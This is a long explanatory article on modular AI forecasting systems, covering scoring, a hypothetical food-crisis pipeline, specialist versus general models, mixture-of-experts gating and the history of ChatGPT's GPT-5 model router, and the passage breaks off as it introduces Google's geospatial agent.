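# Modular AI forecasting systems: joining narrow domain models, and what this does for safety

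## What a modular forecasting system is

A modular forecasting system predicts future events or quantities by joining the outputs of several models, called modules, each of which covers a limited domain or task. The alternative is a general model, which is trained across many domains and handles every question by itself. Forecasters have long used narrow models, especially for weather. Large language models (LLMs), which are general models trained mostly on text, have only recently become good at forecasting, so developers can now choose between the two designs. Some people who work on AI safety prefer modules because they think outsiders can inspect the parts and no single part can do much harm. But modules have to exchange results, and the exchange can go wrong even when every module works.

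### What goes in and what comes out

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes forecasting tasks on any subject using the same few elements. The query specifies the target, the time horizon and, for an event, the rule and date for judging whether it happened. The information set is everything available strictly before the forecast is made. If the target is a quantity, such as next year's maize harvest, the information set may include past harvests, related series such as rainfall, and text such as news reports. The output is then a probability distribution over possible harvests. If the target is an event, the output is a single probability, P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information set.

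The word "strictly" matters when developers test a system on past questions. The search results can include a web page from after the forecast date, or the model's training data can include the outcome. In either case, a good score shows only that the system had access to the answer.

A single probability is hard to grade, because an event with a 20% chance does sometimes happen. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration and sharpness. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that, for example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance occur. They are sharper the further the probabilities are from the average, towards 0 or 1. The Brier score rewards both. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better.

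Suppose that two countries out of ten suffer a food crisis in a given year. Forecaster A gave every country a 20% chance, so A was perfectly calibrated and scored (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Forecaster B gave 40% to five countries, including the two that had crises, and 0% to the rest. B was also perfectly calibrated, since two of the five had a crisis, but scored (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.12. B did better by telling safer countries from riskier ones. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

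### From the question to the number

For example, a modular forecasting system might estimate the probability of a food crisis in one country next year. A food crisis here means that at least a fifth of the population reaches phase 3 ("crisis") or worse on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase scale that governments and UN agencies use. The system has separate modules for weather, harvests, trade and politics. The numbers below are hypothetical.

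The question goes first to the router, which selects the modules to handle it. This question needs all four, whereas one about next month's rain would need only the weather module. The modules cannot all run at once because some need the others' results. The weather module uses sea temperatures and recent rainfall to produce a distribution for rain in the growing season. The harvest module combines that distribution with data on soils and planting, and puts the chance of a failed harvest at 30%. Meanwhile, the politics module estimates how likely neighbouring states are to ban grain exports. The trade module combines the harvest and politics results with world prices and the country's currency reserves. It produces a conditional forecast that if the harvest fails, there is a 40% chance that imports will not fill the gap.

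Modules pass results to each other through an interface, an agreed format that specifies which quantities are passed, in what units, for what period, and with how much uncertainty. Small choices here can have large effects. For example, if the interface carries only the most likely harvest, which is roughly normal, the trade module never receives the 30% chance of failure.

The last part is the aggregator, the rule or model that combines the modules' forecasts into one. Suppose past data show a crisis in 80% of the years when the harvest failed and imports fell short, and in 5% of all other years. The chance of failure and shortfall together is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the final probability is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 14%. With the best-guess interface, the same aggregator would return 5%, even though no module had made a mistake.

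### Four designs under one name

Developers could build this system in at least four ways, and people use the word "modular" for all of them.

**Separate models can be joined by code.** Different teams train the weather, harvest, trade and politics models, and an ordinary program passes results between them in a fixed order. A language model can be one of the parts without controlling the system. In a soybean futures forecaster that Xu and colleagues list, an LLM only extracts the sentiment of news text, and a separate recurrent network (a kind of neural network for sequences) uses that sentiment in its forecast.

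**One language model with specialist tools.** An LLM reads the question, plans the steps, calls the specialist models, passes results between them and writes the final answer. A router that does all this is called an orchestrator. In one example from the same survey, an LLM coordinates three different types of conventional forecasting model for small low-carbon power grids. This system was tested on synthetic data.

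**One language model in several roles.** The "weather analyst" and the "trade analyst" are now the same LLM under different instructions. TradingAgents, a system for financial markets, divides its work between analysts and traders in this way. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that divides the work by task. Agents search the news and forecast the same event, a supervisor agent reconciles their differing answers, and a statistical step then corrects the calibration. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which the company FutureSearch's system forecast whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and gave a probability of 7% after five.

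A **mixture of experts** is a single neural network in which a learned gate sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Timer-S1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model for numerical time series, has this structure.

The designs differ in what actually separates their parts. Parts can differ in their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), their training data, and their permissions (the files, tools and networks they can reach).

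| Design | Separate weights? | Separate training data? | Separate permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models joined by code | Yes | If the developers keep the data apart | If each model runs in its own environment |
| One LLM with specialist tools | Yes | For the tools; the LLM's data covers every domain | For the tools; the LLM can call all of them |
| One LLM in several roles | No | No | If the surrounding program enforces them |
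| Mixture of experts | Yes, but one training run fits them all | No | No |

An orchestrator makes a system less modular. Even if the harvest tool is narrow, the LLM that calls it was trained on text about harvests, trade and politics, receives every intermediate result, and can depart from all of them in its final answer. When one LLM plays several analysts, their agreement is weak evidence because they share any gap in its training. Some developers therefore mix LLMs from different companies. These have separate weights, but their training texts presumably overlap a good deal. In a mixture of experts, nobody assigns the sub-networks to subjects, so there may be no "trade expert" to remove or inspect.

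### How good AI forecasting is in 2026

The main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions, half from data series, such as counts of riots or inflation expectations, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It compares LLMs with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best LLM had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), after adjusting for question difficulty. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that the best LLM would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

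It happened sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, which found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the market questions, a first for AI. By 11 August, the scores on those questions were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. These scores are on the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100% where higher is better and 50% is an uninformed guess.

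There are two reasons to read this as only rough parity. First, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so comparing them with current systems requires statistical extrapolation across different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this extrapolation and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting, but the Institute concedes the point about extrapolation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Second, entrants see a recent market price with each market question, so a high score on these questions, which make up half the benchmark, owes much to the market. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price they had been shown. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none, including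 the superforecasters, did demonstrably better.

More recent contests point the same way. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and machines, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

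AI systems are weaker on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that they did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think they are behind the best humans. The trade module in the food-crisis example answers a conditional question when it forecasts the chance of an import shortfall if the harvest fails.

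On event questions, the leading systems rely overwhelmingly on general models rather than specialists. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, asked the two top outside teams in January 2026 how they worked. xAI gave one general model the question, web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi ran a pipeline that wrote sub-questions and search queries, retrieved and filtered news, collected forecasts from two OpenAI models, and had another LLM weigh the reasoning and write the final number. Cassi's July system kept broadly the same architecture. Its modules handle different steps of the forecasting process, and none specializes in a domain such as weather or trade.

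The extra machinery brings a modest gain. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares the company's full system with the best single-model agent in its test, on about 1,800 questions whose outcomes were already known. The full system did better by 0.010 on a scale like the Brier score. The company ran this test itself and left out the newest models at full effort because of their cost. Astral Codex Ten puts plain general models about six months behind the specialised systems. Money and engineering may matter less than either figure implies. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man won the Cup with a bot that took under 150 hours to build, beating four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. None of these comparisons tests dividing knowledge by domain, as the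 food-crisis design proposes.

For numerical series, however, Xu and colleagues find no good evidence that LLMs extrapolate more accurately than specialised models. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several LLM-based forecasters left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. The case for a specialist model in the food-crisis system is therefore strongest for weather and harvests, and weakest for politics, where much of the evidence is text.

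### The safety case and the worry

There are two safety arguments for modules. The first is that people can inspect more of the system. The food-crisis system produces intermediate results that are easy to interpret, such as a 30% chance of a failed harvest, and an agronomist can check that figure against past seasons without understanding the rest of the system. If the 14% looks wrong, people can check specific parts for the error. The second argument is that each module can do less, which limits the damage if one malfunctions or is stolen. A weather model trained only on atmospheric data, for example, cannot write a persuasive lie or break into a computer. Safety researchers call such limits containment. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal to get broad capability from many narrow services, applies this idea to AI as a whole.

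Joining the modules can create failures that none of them has alone. The harvest module may report crop years while the trade module uses calendar years. The final forecast may count a drought twice, once through the harvest and again through grain prices that already reflect it. Export bans raise prices, high prices cause unrest, and unrest leads to more bans, so a small error can grow as it passes around the loop. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents attributes some disasters to such interactions among parts. The fault can also be hard to find afterwards. Xu and colleagues warn that when a system splits the work between a language model and a numerical forecaster, one cannot tell from the final forecast's error alone whether the reasoning, the handover or the prediction went wrong.

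## Dividing a forecast into domains and building the narrow models

Many of these failures depend on where the developers drew the lines between modules. For example, grain that rots in a port warehouse could count as a harvest problem or a trade problem. If each team assumes that the other has covered it, no module forecasts it.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The food-crisis system is divided by subject. Developers can also divide a system by region, with one model per country, or by type of evidence, with separate modules for satellite images, price series and news. They often divide models of physical systems by component. Some climate scientists train separate models of the atmosphere and the ocean, and engineers of self-driving cars may separate detecting vehicles from deciding whether to brake.

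Each of these ways of dividing a forecast separates things that are connected. Country models split river basins and grain markets that cross borders, and modules for different types of evidence can count the same drought more than once.

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon proposed a useful test: a system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between the parts, which are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose we make a grid with a row and a column for each cubicle, keep cubicles from the same room next to each other, and fill in the rate at which heat flows between each pair per degree of temperature difference. The large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside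 the blocks is below some small threshold.

Over a few hours, the temperature inside each room evens out almost independently of the other rooms. Over several days, the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. This slower interaction matters most for a forecasting system. If harvests affect trade only through a few totals, the interface between their modules can be short, and separate teams can build them without knowing much about each other's work.

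In the food-crisis example, the boundary around weather is a good one. Winds, pressure and humidity constantly affect one another, while the harvest module needs little more than rain and temperature for each farming district. Weather strongly affects the harvest, so the boundary fails a strict reading of Simon's test. But the influence runs almost entirely in one direction, since a failed harvest barely changes that season's weather. The harvest module can therefore run after the weather module and send nothing back.

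Harvest and trade are harder to separate. A national harvest total may hide a crop failure in a province where bad roads delay imports. Reporting a total for each province would probably fix this, but would make the interface longer.

Trade and politics fail the test, because export bans and rising prices feed each other, sometimes within days. The connection is weak in quiet years, and a developer who measured it then would put the two in separate modules, but it becomes strong in the years the system is meant to predict. Simon allowed for this kind of exception. He wrote that most prices depend mainly on a few others, but that household consumption has strong links to most of the economy. *The architecture of complexity*, a later commentary on Simon's essay of the same name, objects more generally that complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could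 only hope these matter less than the rest. They matter a great deal in food crises, so it may be better to build one module for trade and politics together, even though it would be broader and harder to inspect.

Dividing by subject may also be a poor choice for numerical series. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of small specialist models, one divided by application domain, such as energy, and the other by data frequency, such as hourly or monthly. The frequency specialists had about 5% less error than the domain specialists. As a control, the team combined several general models trained on the same data that differed only in their random starting points. The domain specialists beat this control by only about one percentage point, while the frequency specialists beat it by four to six.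 This may be because hourly electricity demand has more in common with hourly road traffic than with annual electricity demand.

### Three ways to build a module

Developers can train a model from scratch on data from one domain, usually for a narrow task. For example, a model trained only on the temperatures of a few electricity transformers has no information about anything else and can output only a temperature.

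Developers can also take a general model and fine-tune it on domain data. In full fine-tuning all the weights can change, which takes a lot of computing and can lead the model to memorise a small dataset. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) explains low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing. LoRA freezes each large matrix of weights W, with d rows and k columns, and adds a correction BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, developers train 65,536 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. They can add BA to W afterwards, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. A fine-tuned module is narrow in the last stage of its training and the task it was tuned for, but it may retain much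 of its earlier general training.

The third option is to prompt a general model into a role, for example by telling it to answer as a grain-trade analyst. This takes minutes, and the module improves whenever the developer swaps in a better model. But the model keeps all its other knowledge, and a different prompt can bring it out.

Training from scratch looks safest of the three, because a model cannot reveal or misuse what it never learned. But it also needs the most domain data, because the model has to learn everything from that data. Whether narrow modules are practical therefore depends partly on how much data they need.

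### The argument that parts need less data

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) argues that a system of separate parts can need far fewer training examples than one network trained end to end. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who both worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, compare two ways to build a self-driving car. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn camera and radar signals directly into steering and acceleration. In the modular approach, developers train or program separate parts with clear jobs, such as finding vehicles or lanes.

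Suppose a car may fail at most once in a million drives. Testers need around a million drives to see even one failure, so they cannot tell from fewer whether an end-to-end system is good enough. In general, the number of examples needed to check a system grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted failure rate. Training the system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples.

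A modular car may hit another vehicle only if several things go wrong together: the camera module misses the vehicle, the radar module misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_T. Suppose that each is nearly independent of the ones before it, in the sense that they raise its probability by at most a factor c. Then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

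If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can estimate each probability from millions of examples, instead of collecting the 10¹⁸ needed to observe the combined failure.

The paper also shows that if m tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. A million such tests of an end-to-end system therefore show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than about once in 80,000 drives. If the same million examples contain none of the three events, the bound for the modular system is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

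The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the events are nearly independent, which is false if heavy rain affects the camera and the radar together. The second is that developers have labels for each part, so someone has to mark the vehicles in the images, whereas an end-to-end system can learn from recordings of people driving. The third is that the chance of an accident when all the sub-modules work is close to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who give a bursting tyre as an example of what could cause such an accident, add this chance to the sub-modules' failure probabilities to get the bound for the whole car.

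This argument is weaker for forecasting. The car is safe because its detectors back each other up, so it crashes only if all of them fail, but the food-crisis system is a chain in which one bad module is enough to spoil the forecast. Forecasts can also be wrong when every module works correctly, because the future is uncertain and some causes, such as a sudden war, may fall outside every module.

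Near-independence is doubtful too. Suppose that a severe harvest failure and an export ban by a neighbour each happen in 1% of years. If they were independent, they would coincide once in 10,000 years, too rarely for anyone to learn the rate from past coincidences. Two modules could each learn one of the 1% rates, and the system could multiply them. But the same drought may hit both countries. If the neighbour bans exports in 20% of the years when the harvest fails, the true rate is one in 500, and multiplying the separate figures understates the risk by a factor of 20. The formula's c would then be 20, making the bound of little use. The idea of near-decomposability applies here again, because parts that interact strongly are hard to learn separately.

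Unlike in driving, the point about labels is an argument for using modules here. National food crises are rare, but thousands of farming districts have decades of rain and yield records that a harvest module can learn from. A model trained only on whether a crisis happened cannot use those records directly.

Some newer theory addresses the value of such intermediate records, although it concerns models that generate text step by step, applying the same learned function T times in a row. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of functions, the number of training examples needed does not grow with T if the examples show every step. If they show only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to T. But the steps can also be harder to learn than the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case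 in which the final answer after two steps is the same whatever the underlying function is, so a learner needs no examples to predict the answer but many to learn the step. Similarly, if a country's grain reserves could cover any harvest failure, building a module to forecast harvests in detail would be wasted effort.

### The argument for shared training

Training on many domains together can also reduce the data a model needs, if what it learns in one domain helps in another. In *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026) gave two models only 48 hours of readings from a road traffic sensor. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and learns only from the data at hand, could not compute the weekly patterns it relied on and missed the height of the daily peaks. Google's TimesFM 2.0, a general model for numerical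 series, had trained on many daily cycles and predicted both rush hours.

The same effect appears within a single industry. According to Xu and colleagues, the leading entries in M5, a retail sales forecasting competition, relied heavily on cross-learning. Cross-learning means training one model on many series at once instead of fitting a separate model to each.

In Earth science, the best-known case is Aurora, which a team led by Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained one network on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned versions of it for high-resolution weather, air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. These versions outperformed established operational forecasts on most measures, which shows that one shared base can produce good modules for several domains. But the operational forecasts for air quality and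 waves came from physics-based simulations, so beating them does not by itself show how much the air-quality version gained from training on weather data.

Narrow modules can share most of their training. Kayaalp and colleagues trained one small general model for 200,000 steps, then made specialists by fine-tuning copies of it for 1,000 steps each on different parts of the data. On average, these were as accurate as specialists trained from scratch, and the whole set took about a tenth of the training time. This method is better for accuracy and training time but worse for containment, because every specialist starts from a model that was trained on all the domains.

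### Specialists against general models on numerical series

Fair comparisons are hard to find because general models have often been trained on the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to test such models had never appeared in any model's training data. They avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known mathematical processes. They used these series to compare TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with classical statistical methods that fit each series separately.

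Neither the general model nor the classical methods were more accurate overall. TimesFM-3, the general model, was the safer choice for short forecasts. Over 12 steps, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given type of series, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one type. The classical methods did worst when they had only two seasonal cycles to learn from. ARIMA, a classical method, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when it had four or more cycles and the kind of data it assumes. At steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3 also wrongly forecast a decline in series that had levelled off and stayed level. The two approaches were statistically tied on 101 real macroeconomic series from after the models' documented training data.

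Soni and colleagues compared three general models with four that they trained separately on each dataset. The table shows the best of each kind. Each score is the model's average error divided by the average error of a simple rule that repeats the last day or week, so lower is better.

| Data | Best general model | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of electricity transformers | 1.046 (TimesFM 2.5) | 0.573 (XGBoost) |
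| Road traffic | 0.482 (TimesFM 2.0) | 0.514 (XGBoost) |
| Exchange rates | 2.167 (TimesFM 2.5) | 2.460 (PatchTST) |
| Mixed daily series from the M4 competition | 1.212 (Chronos) | 1.211 (DLinear) |

The specialist's clear win is on transformer temperatures, where it was trained on about two years of readings from the same sensors. The general models' narrow win on traffic may come partly from memorization, since their training data often include this dataset. The ranking also depends on how error is measured, as XGBoost came first on all four datasets on two other common measures.

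Laglil and colleagues tested fine-tuning on 23 datasets and found that it consistently made general models more accurate. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned general models with small models built for the task. The general models did not consistently outperform the small ones by enough to justify their size. The specialists of Kayaalp and colleagues, which are also small, use 4 million parameters at a time and performed about as well as general models with 205 to 500 million.

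For the food-crisis system, this suggests using a specialist model to forecast harvests in districts with decades of records, and a general time-series model where records cover only a season or two.

### Specialists against general language models

General language models have not made specialised models obsolete for structured data such as tables, molecules and time series. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data and found no evidence that language models had generally replaced specialised ones. Language models were competitive in some settings, such as when there were very few training examples. In other settings, researchers who had tried a language-based approach often added a specialised part later. For instance, chemists brought back tools for molecular structure after text-based models failed to keep track of rings and branches.

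However, narrow language models have done badly at tasks that require reasoning in words. *AtmosSci-Bench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on multiple-choice problems from graduate-level atmospheric science. Experts turned 67 textbook problems into templates with changeable numbers, so that a model could not simply recall the answer. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a language model with extra training on climate texts, answered 19.7% and 27.9% of the questions correctly. General models trained to reason at length scored between 69.6% and 89.4%.

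This result is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. ClimateGPT started from an older base model, which Li and colleagues did not test, so the climate training may have helped, hurt or done nothing. ClimateGPT could also handle only 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, against 32,000 for the reasoning models, one of which did noticeably worse when the testers cut its limit to 4,000. The questions were also textbook problems, not forecasts. The result does show that a domain model can fall far behind if its developers do not rebuild it whenever general models improve.

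The most direct test on world events favours specialists, but only slightly. In *ThinkTank-ME*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) forecast events in the Middle East with a set of country experts. They divided a database of political events, each recorded as who did what to whom and when, among 35 countries and regions. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, on the separate parts and prompted each copy to answer as a geopolitical expert. Given the recent history, the system had to name the missing party in a new event, such as whom a certain government would threaten next. The test events happened after Llama's training data ended. The table gives the share of correct answers.

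| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning | 15.5% |
| One country expert, chosen for each question | 18.6% |
| One model fine-tuned on all the data | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI | 23.5% |
| Majority vote of all the experts | 23.6% |
| Vote of selected experts, weighted by confidence | 24.6% |

The best version beat the single fine-tuned model by 1.9 percentage points, but it also used voting, which often improves accuracy even when the voters have the same training. Li and colleagues did not test a vote among several models fine-tuned on all the data, so the gain may have little to do with dividing the work by country. Much better general models than GPT-4o were available by 2026.

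The results varied by country. On Yemen, the best version of ThinkTank-ME got 51.6% right and GPT-4o got 37.9%. On Israel, GPT-4o did better, with 22.2% to ThinkTank-ME's 18.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that large general models do well on countries with a lot of news coverage and worse on the others. That is a good reason to train on regional data, but not necessarily to split the data up, since the single model trained on every country scored 49.9% on Yemen.

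When the system used one expert per question, it did four points worse than this single model. Either the router often chose the wrong expert, or the experts were weaker than the model fine-tuned on all the countries. The published comparisons do not show which explanation is right, because they compare each expert only with the original Llama.

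## How the router chooses which models to use

A router usually runs before any module does, so it must use the question alone to predict which modules will help. In the food-crisis system, it has to select the weather module for a question about maize imports, even if the question never mentions rain. Routers range from a few rows of learned numbers inside a neural network to a large language model that writes out a plan.

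### The gate in a mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, the router is a small gate that developers train together with the experts. In a language model of this kind, every layer that contains experts has its own gate, and each gate makes a new choice for every token, so answering one question can take many thousands of routing choices.

The token reaches the gate as a list of numbers, x. For each expert i, the gate has a list of learned weights wᵢ of the same length. It multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results to get a score, sᵢ = wᵢ · x. The softmax function then turns the scores of all N experts into positive numbers that add up to 1:

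pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)].

In top-k selection, the gate keeps the k experts with the highest values of p and rescales those values so they add up to 1 again. Only these experts process the token. The layer's output is the average of their outputs, weighted by the rescaled values.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the scores for one token are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to about 12.12, so the values of p are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The gate keeps the first two experts and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs were the single numbers 10 and 20 (real outputs are long lists), the layer would output 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. The layer skips the other two experts for this token so that the network can store many more weights than it has to use at once.

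Without a correction, the gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Training improves only the experts that run, so an expert with a small early lead gets better, earns higher scores and runs even more often. Developers prevent this with load balancing. One common method, which Google's Switch Transformer popularised in 2021, adds a penalty during training:

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N).

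Here fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average of pᵢ over a batch of tokens, and α is a small constant that sets the penalty's strength. Without α, the penalty for four evenly used experts is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token in the batch had the scores in the example, the first two experts would each get half of the assignments, and the penalty would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.22), or about 1.7.

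The penalty discourages experts that cover a single subject. If 2% of the training text is about grain, an expert that handled only grain would get far less than a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty would push the router to send it other text as well.

### A classifier that picks one model

A query router reads the whole question once and sends it to a single model. One simple rule is to pick the model with the highest v × q − c, where q is the estimated chance that the model answers well, v is the value of a good answer, and c is the cost of running the model.

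For example, a cheap model might have a 70% chance of answering well at a cost of 1 cent, and a strong model an 80% chance at a cost of 10 cents. If a good answer is worth 50 cents, the cheap model has the higher expected value after subtracting its cost, at 34 cents versus 30. If a good answer is worth $2, the strong model has the higher value, at $1.50 versus $1.39.

Estimating q is the hard part, because in normal use developers see how well the chosen model did, but not how well the others would have done. Feedback on forecasts also comes late. Developers can't score a forecast of next year's harvest until next year, and by then they may have replaced the models. They can train the router on past questions instead, but then they have to make sure that none of the models had access to the outcomes.

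A query router is also a poor fit for questions that need several modules. Sending the food-crisis question to any one of the four modules would lose most of the relevant information.

### What happened to the GPT-5 router

The best-known query router was part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The models differed in how long they worked on an answer, not in subject. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

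GPT-5's router failed on launch day, 7 August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Nothing in this account suggests that either model was faulty. In the full post, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Altman also promised to adjust the boundary between the two models, show users more clearly which one was answering, and make it easier to choose the reasoning model by hand. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2025) reports that users were unhappy with the router itself.

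OpenAI soon began using the router for safety as well. In September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. The company said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

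Some people who had chosen the older GPT-4o objected when other models began to answer them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 3 October, OpenAI began sending the rerouted messages to an updated version of the fast model, which could handle them as well as the reasoning model did and answer sooner, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

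OpenAI has since removed most of the original router. On 11 December 2025, it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI said it did this to maximize choice, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the change to users' expectation that faster means better. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the control for automatic switching into a settings menu for paying users, and on 14 September it removed the feature from the Plus and Pro plans. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes.

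By late October 2026, most paying users chose for themselves how long the model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for every level from "Instant" to "Extra High", with a different model only for "Pro". OpenAI had said at the GPT-5 launch that it planned to merge the two models into one. It had also worked to make the change less noticeable, and its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that extra effort should feel like the same model taking more time. Automatic thinking remains a setting in the Business plan, and ChatGPT may change models when a user reaches a usage limit.

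This history is weak evidence against routers in general, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of answers with and without the router. Its users could also choose a model themselves fairly easily, since most people know whether they want a quick answer or a careful one. But someone asking a forecasting system about a food crisis may not know that the answer depends on a neighbouring country's export policy, and so may not know which models to choose.

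### An orchestrator that plans and calls modules

An orchestrator can change its plan as it works, because it reads each module's result before deciding what to call next. For example, if the harvest module gives a 30% chance of failure, the orchestrator can call the trade module to forecast imports if the harvest fails. But because the orchestrator is a general model, it can also skip the modules and answer from what it learned in training.

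When a system has dozens or hundreds of modules, the router has to search for the right ones. *ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a search for geopolitical forecasting. Each expert agent has a short profile that lists its region, subjects, sources of evidence, estimated reliability, running cost and known limitations.

The system first works out what expertise a question needs. A question about Middle Eastern oil exports might need experts on Saudi politics, US policy and energy markets. The system then retrieves matching expert profiles and ranks them by relevance, closeness to the region or actors involved, past reliability, cost, and how much each expert would add to those already chosen. A coordinator combines the experts' forecasts and reasoning. If the experts disagree, the coordinator can compare their evidence and track records instead of taking a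 plain average.

The router considers what each expert adds to the others in order to avoid redundancy. Suppose two grain-price experts each score 0.9 for relevance and an expert on port strikes scores 0.6. If the router chose the top two by relevance alone, it would pick both price experts, which may rely on the same market data, and leave out the expert on port strikes.

Cai and colleagues present this as a design and report no results. They give no formula for weighing the criteria. Reliability may be the hardest to estimate, because an expert on coups in one country will have few past forecasts to check. One test they suggest, a comparison with randomly chosen experts, would be especially useful. If random experts did just as well, the benefit would come from combining several forecasts and not from the search.

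### Google's test of an orchestrator

*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, October 2026), Google's evaluation of its agent, gives much better evidence about orchestrators. In the agent, Gemini, Google's general language model, uses satellite images, maps, population statistics, and weather and flood models to answer questions about places. The researchers kept the language model fixed and varied what they built around it.

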